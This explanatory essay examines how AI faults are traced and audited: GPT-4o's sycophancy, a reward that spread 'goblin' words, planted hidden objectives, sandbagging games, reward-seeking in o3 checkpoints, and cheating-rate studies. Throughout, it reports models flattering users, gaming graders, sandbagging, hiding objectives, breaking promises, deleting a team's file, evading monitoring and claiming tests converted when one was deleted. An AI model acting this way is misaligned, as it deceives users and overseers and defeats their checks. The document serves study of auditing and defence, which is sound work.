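OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new version. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. But the test was not independent of the reward, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and the model had trained on the same sort of feedback. A model optimized for approval should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved.

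The only warning came from people who had talked to the model, including some expert testers who felt it was slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, while three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. OpenAI went with favourable numbers over the testers' subjective doubts, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

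In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries similarly report that the teams who analyzed the update found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters describe a model retrained without the thumbs signal, which would have tested this explanation directly. The thumbs data very plausibly contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery it caused.

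The rollback did not fully solve the problem either. The restored version dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version to preserve gains in mathematics, science and coding. An auditor who compares a faulty model only with its immediate predecessor may underestimate the fault, because the predecessor may share it.

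OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It also committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) now lists fixed tests, adversarial audits, and monitoring during training and deployment.

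### The creature words

The second fault built up over several releases. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the team to count those words too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look alarming at the time.

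The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI looked at where they appeared. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one called Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. This linked the words to the personality but not yet to a reward, because Nerdy's system prompt asked for "playful use of language", which could have produced some of the creature mentions by itself.

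OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither, and looked at how the reward signals scored them. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

OpenAI doesn't report the size of the difference or the number of datasets. The smallest number of datasets that can produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creature words. A fair coin lands heads at least 16 times in 21 tosses only about 1.3% of the time. But an auditor who applied that standard to 20 independent, harmless reward signals would have nearly a one in four chance of suspecting at least one. The finding is more convincing here because the clustering had already pointed to the same personality.

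Same-task comparisons also don't isolate the effect of the word "goblin". An answer that contains it is probably more playful throughout, and the playfulness may have raised the reward. Only a matched-answer test, ideally run before training, would show whether the word itself raised it.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the "goblin" mentions came from other conversations. OpenAI therefore tracked the two words over training and found that their use increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For instance, mentions might rise from 1% to 4% of answers with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.04% without it. Training would produce this pattern if it added the same amount to the word's log-odds everywhere. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the personality training to the model's general behaviour.

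OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking's mentions of creatures dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. For Codex, its coding app, OpenAI resorted to an instruction not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. People noticed this instruction before OpenAI explained it, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

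### How reused outputs can spread a habit

Developers often use a model's own answers as examples for *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate given responses. If a reward has made a word more common, more of those examples contain it, and the next model starts out more likely to use it. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as related tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

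OpenAI does not report training a model without these examples. GPT-5.5 may also have trained on the Nerdy reward itself, so the contribution of the reused outputs is unknown.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested part of this explanation by fine-tuning small open models on answers that mentioned goblins. They used either a system prompt describing a persona or no system prompt during fine-tuning, then counted goblin mentions under different prompts.

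| Fine-tuning on goblin answers | Mentions with the persona prompt | Mentions with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With a persona prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Persona training alone barely affected other conversations. When the model had first been trained without a system prompt, the same persona training raised mentions in other conversations from 46.4% to 68.0%. This fits OpenAI's explanation, because reused outputs could put a habit into the general training data, which would help later persona training spread it.

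Reinforcement learning may not need that help, though. Zhao and colleagues also used GRPO to train a model on programming problems with a grader that it could cheat. Under the system prompt used in training, the trained model cheated in 49.8% of its answers. Under three other prompts, it cheated in between 42% and 55%, including 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly told it not to exploit the reward. A standing instruction like the one in Codex may therefore be a weak remedy for a habit learned from a reward.

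A KL penalty that applied only to the model's behaviour without a system prompt worked better. It cut cheating to at most 0.2% under all four prompts. Accuracy under the training prompt rose from 38.0% to 44.2%, close to the 45.4% reached without the penalty. An ordinary KL penalty of the same weight also stopped the cheating, but accuracy rose only to 40.7%.

### A procedure for tracing a trait

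An auditor can repeat the steps of the goblin investigation if the developer has kept the training outputs and the separate score from each reward signal:

1. Find where the trait clusters. Count it per response for each system prompt, product, topic and model version. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of such habits, warns that raw frequency is not enough and suggests comparing words with a matched baseline for the same genre. A trait that appears in every kind of conversation, as GPT-4o's flattery did, may cluster only in time, after a particular update.
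2. Compare outputs for the same task with and without the trait, under each reward signal separately. The combined reward can hide the source. If one signal favours the trait by 0.3 points and another penalizes it by 0.3, the total shows nothing until someone changes the weights. For a trait without a keyword, a person or a judge has to sort the outputs first.
3. Track the trait across saved versions of the model, both in the setting where the suspected reward applied and outside it. If it rises in both, withdrawing that setting from the product will leave some of the trait behind.
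4. Search the data that later models will train on, including fine-tuning examples and preference pairs. Look for related forms as well as the one that users reported, and read some of the matches before filtering, since a filter for "frog" would mostly remove good examples.

These steps show which reward is associated with the trait. A short training run from the same starting model, with that reward removed, would test whether the reward causes the trait.

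### Faults that users don't report

Most of the evidence in both cases comes from OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries provide a partial check on the GPT-4o case, although some of the employees they interviewed spoke with the company's approval. Outsiders could notice the creature words and read the Codex instruction, but the figures linking the habit to the Nerdy reward come from OpenAI. In September 2026, the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, and it runs that disclosure process itself. In November, it announced the first reviews by outside assessors working on its premises.

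Both faults were also easy for users to notice. Someone who asks about a silly business idea can recognize flattery, and someone who asks about tax is likely to notice a goblin in the answer. Users are much less likely to report a model that has stopped naming former capitals or that leaves a warning out of a summary. The two solved cases therefore give no estimate of how many less noticeable faults remain.

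Developers can search for some of these faults without waiting for complaints. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find conversations in which the user's mood worsens and then check whether ChatGPT did something wrong. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models, and users seemed not to have noticed some of the faults. But because the search starts from signs of displeasure, it could miss faults that please users, such as the flattery from GPT-4o that users in the A/B test liked.

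## What auditors find with different kinds of access

OpenAI used its own training records to trace ChatGPT's goblins to a reward. Several research groups have tested how well auditors can find faults with either more access than that or less. They train a known fault into a model, give the model to human or automated auditors who don't know what the fault is, and see who finds it.

### A model trained to please reward models

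Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an influential exercise of this kind at Anthropic, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They fine-tuned a model on documents about the supposed preferences of reward models. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), there were 52 of these preferences, all invented. One was that reward models score recipes higher for containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. They then trained the model to act on some of the preferences and to hide that it was doing so. The model also acted on preferences it had only seen in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general aim of scoring highly with reward models.

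Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed. Because that team had neither the weights nor the data, the exercise can't show which mattered more.

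In one technique from this exercise, auditors have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Training had taught the model to hide its objective in its own replies, but the model might still reveal it when writing as the user.

*Diff Mining* later recovered many of the planted preferences by looking for words whose scores fine-tuning had changed. "Chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language in one of the invented preferences, stood out, and "AI" was among the top words. An auditor needs two versions of the model for this comparison. The words identify only topics, so the auditor still has to find out what the model does with chocolate and why.

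### Automated auditors

A study of one model with one hidden objective is weak evidence about auditing in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All then received either milder or stronger training against confessing it.

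The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
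| Model continues a reply that the auditor has begun | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the second, third and fourth rows, another language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the tools. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, these three tools did no better than ordinary chat.

Success also depended on the behaviour. With Petri's summaries, the auditor discovered a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 with chat alone. It discovered a hidden concern with animal welfare more often with chat alone, succeeding 60 times compared with 37 with the summaries.

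Tools that used the models' internals helped less than the best prompting tools. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, they made almost no difference.

Continuing raw text worked in 86.6% of investigations of the document-trained models with milder concealment training. For models trained on conversations, the gains were modest and mostly disappeared with stronger concealment training. Like those models, a model that picks up a fault from an evaluator's scores has not read a description of the fault, so it may be closer to these harder cases.

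### Telling a fault from a harmless oddity

All 56 models in *AuditBench* had a hidden behavior, so an auditor that suspected every model would always have been right. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models. One team at UK AISI trained two models to sandbag, or hide an ability, on certain tests and gave three harmless models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team then had to tell the sandbagging models from the harmless ones.

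The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing activations, and classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly judged all three harmless ones to be sandbagging. After another 80 hours, in which the team could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

The most useful method was to train a model on a single correct answer from the test. This restored both sandbagging models to full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The same method might bring back answers that a judge has trained a policy to withhold, such as the former capitals, but Taylor and colleagues tested only models designed to underperform. They also note that accidental faults may be easier to find than faults planted by a team trying to win.

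### Reward-seeking

The model that added chocolate to recipes was acting on a belief about what earns a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking* and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A policy can exploit a judge without reward-seeking. The policies that stopped naming former capitals may just have acquired a habit, which would not change if they came to believe that the judge now rewarded naming them.

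Suppose the shop has two models. One applies the returns rules, and the other predicts which answer the judge will accept. As long as the judge accepts only correct answers, both models write the same answers and get the same rewards, so training doesn't favor the first. The second model can behave well throughout training and differ from the first only later, when no judge is present or when its prediction of what the judge will accept changes. If the judge makes a mistake during training, the second model gives the wrong answer the judge accepts and scores higher than the first.

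Auditors can detect only some grader awareness by reading a model's reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor detected signs of grader awareness in the model's activations in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In those cases, neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measure reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. They fine-tune the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and training manuals that describe the grader's preference as fact. Stating the preference in a prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognize the test.

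They make two copies of the model. One learns that the grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code while users prefer single ones, and the other learns the reverse. The second preference is necessary because a model that had read only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing, and adopt the style to please them. The researchers then compare how often the two copies use double quotation marks:

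Δ = logit R(grader wants double, users want single) − logit R(grader wants single, users want double)

R is the rate of double quotation marks, and logit R is log(R/(1 − R)). A positive Δ means the model agrees with the grader.

To validate the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tests, perhaps because the original model already did.

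They then applied the method to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3, none of which had safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, whether against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The results changed much less during training when the conflict was between two of those other parties.

Another test used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

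| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The model's belief that the grader rewarded completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

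The late checkpoint already broke its promise in close to 87% of cases before reading any of the documents, so their main effect was to make it honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. An auditor who saw only the copy with that belief would have seen a model that kept its promise nine times in ten.

Højmark and colleagues checked several alternative explanations for the change, including that later checkpoints absorb documents better or recall them more often because they reason for longer, and concluded that none adequately accounts for it. The figures don't describe the released o3, and the size of the effect varies between models. Training that rewarded cheating raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

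Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that models could acquire aims related to reward-seeking but with different risks. For instance, a model might pursue deployment regardless of the reward it gets. According to the article, pure reward-seekers would probably be noticeable at first, but this is less certain for some of the alternatives.

### Why less cheating doesn't settle the question

The newest models from some developers cheat much less on tests. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.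 In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using.

OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorized or destructive actions. These results are good evidence that some recent models do less visible harm on tasks like those in the tests, but they don't show why.

A reward-seeking model that believes graders punish cheating would also score close to zero. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). Running Gray Swan's scenarios on two copies of a model, fine-tuned to hold opposite beliefs about the grader, would help separate the explanations, but auditors would need permission to do the fine-tuning.

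The average could also hide a fault concentrated in one scenario. Gray Swan averages over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the others would score 0.8%.

Agents that rarely cheat when working alone may cheat more in groups. In experiments with six frontier models, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that such agents cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated.

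Measured cheating rates also depend on how closely auditors read the logs. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) individually audited 1,518 attempts at cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successful attempts involved cheating, whereas earlier audits of similar tasks had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successes. UK AISI tested five models on such tasks in July 2026. All five cheated and most would not admit it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal all of the cheating, according to 茄子 (2026) in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the tests. Based on its own tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI likewise calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

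Many of the faults that evaluators pass on to models do not involve cheating. A model could score 0% on Gray Swan's test and still refuse to name former capitals or leave a safety warning out of a summary.

### What each kind of access can reveal

| Access | Faults it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Habits in ordinary conversations, cheating that shows up in an agent's logs, and omissions if the auditor also has the source document | Which reward caused them, and whether the model behaves the same way outside tests |
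| Model weights | Answers that the model knows but withholds, unwritten signs of grader awareness, and reward-seeking | Which reward caused them |
| Training data | Preference pairs in which an irrelevant trait accompanies the better answer, and examples that carry an older model's habits into a new one | Errors in the scores given during reinforcement learning |
| Reward signals | Unwanted preferences for length, confidence or a certain word, kinds of correct answer that a judge rejects, and graders that could see the reasoning | Whether the policy learned from the error |
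| Training checkpoints | When a trait appeared, how common it was at the start and how fast it spread | Which of the rewards in use at the time caused it |

"Reward signals" here means both the recorded scores and the ability to have the evaluator score new answers. Without them, an auditor who has all the training text can still miss the cause. In the former capitals example, the questions were ordinary trivia, and the problem was only in the judge's verdicts.

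An auditor who has the evaluator can also look for faults before any policy has learned them. But a policy may barely learn a reward model's preference, so the auditor still needs the trained model to measure the damage and the starting checkpoint to calculate exposure.

### What outside auditors get

Much of what developers disclosed about reward signals in 2026 concerned particular incidents, such as the graders that saw reasoning and the reward behind the goblins. Even for these incidents, OpenAI did not publish the size of the goblin bonus or the scale of the training in which graders saw reasoning.

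Access for outside groups varies widely. Apollo Research's study with OpenAI used and fine-tuned unreleased o3 checkpoints. Anthropic shared transcripts with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. At the other extreme, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used no developer's private records. Zhang's team at Transluce, a research organization, analysed 8,600 real coding-agent sessions from a public dataset and from its own use. About 2% of the sessions contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of overstating success. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one of them.

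Casper and colleagues make the general case for wider access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argue that auditors with a model's weights can attack it more effectively, study its internal workings and fine-tune it. Access to documents, code and data from its development also lets auditors examine how the developer built the model and design better-targeted tests. The researchers ask auditors to state what access they had, since a clean result from prompts alone is weaker evidence than one from a fuller investigation.

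Preparing for an outside review can also expose gaps in an internal one. Anthropic had already searched its records for security incidents in which models under test had internet access. While assembling transcripts for METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident there. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning.

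The main objection to giving auditors more access is security. Stolen weights can't be recalled, and training methods are trade secrets. Casper and colleagues acknowledge the risk and propose technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as having auditors work on the developer's premises. OpenAI's new on-site reviews take this approach.

A second objection is that extra access may not help enough to justify providing it. In *AuditBench*, the three best tools used only the model's outputs, though they needed an interface that let the auditor begin the model's reply or drop the chat format, which ordinary chat apps don't offer. The result comes from one small automated auditor looking for planted behaviours, and it doesn't cover access to reward signals, which the auditor did not have.

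Published descriptions of reward signals, if detailed, could end up in the training data of later models and help reward-seeking ones predict their graders. Højmark and colleagues changed models' behaviour by training them on documents about what graders reward. They used millions of words, so a single published description would presumably have far less effect. A developer can avoid the risk by showing the signals to auditors in confidence.
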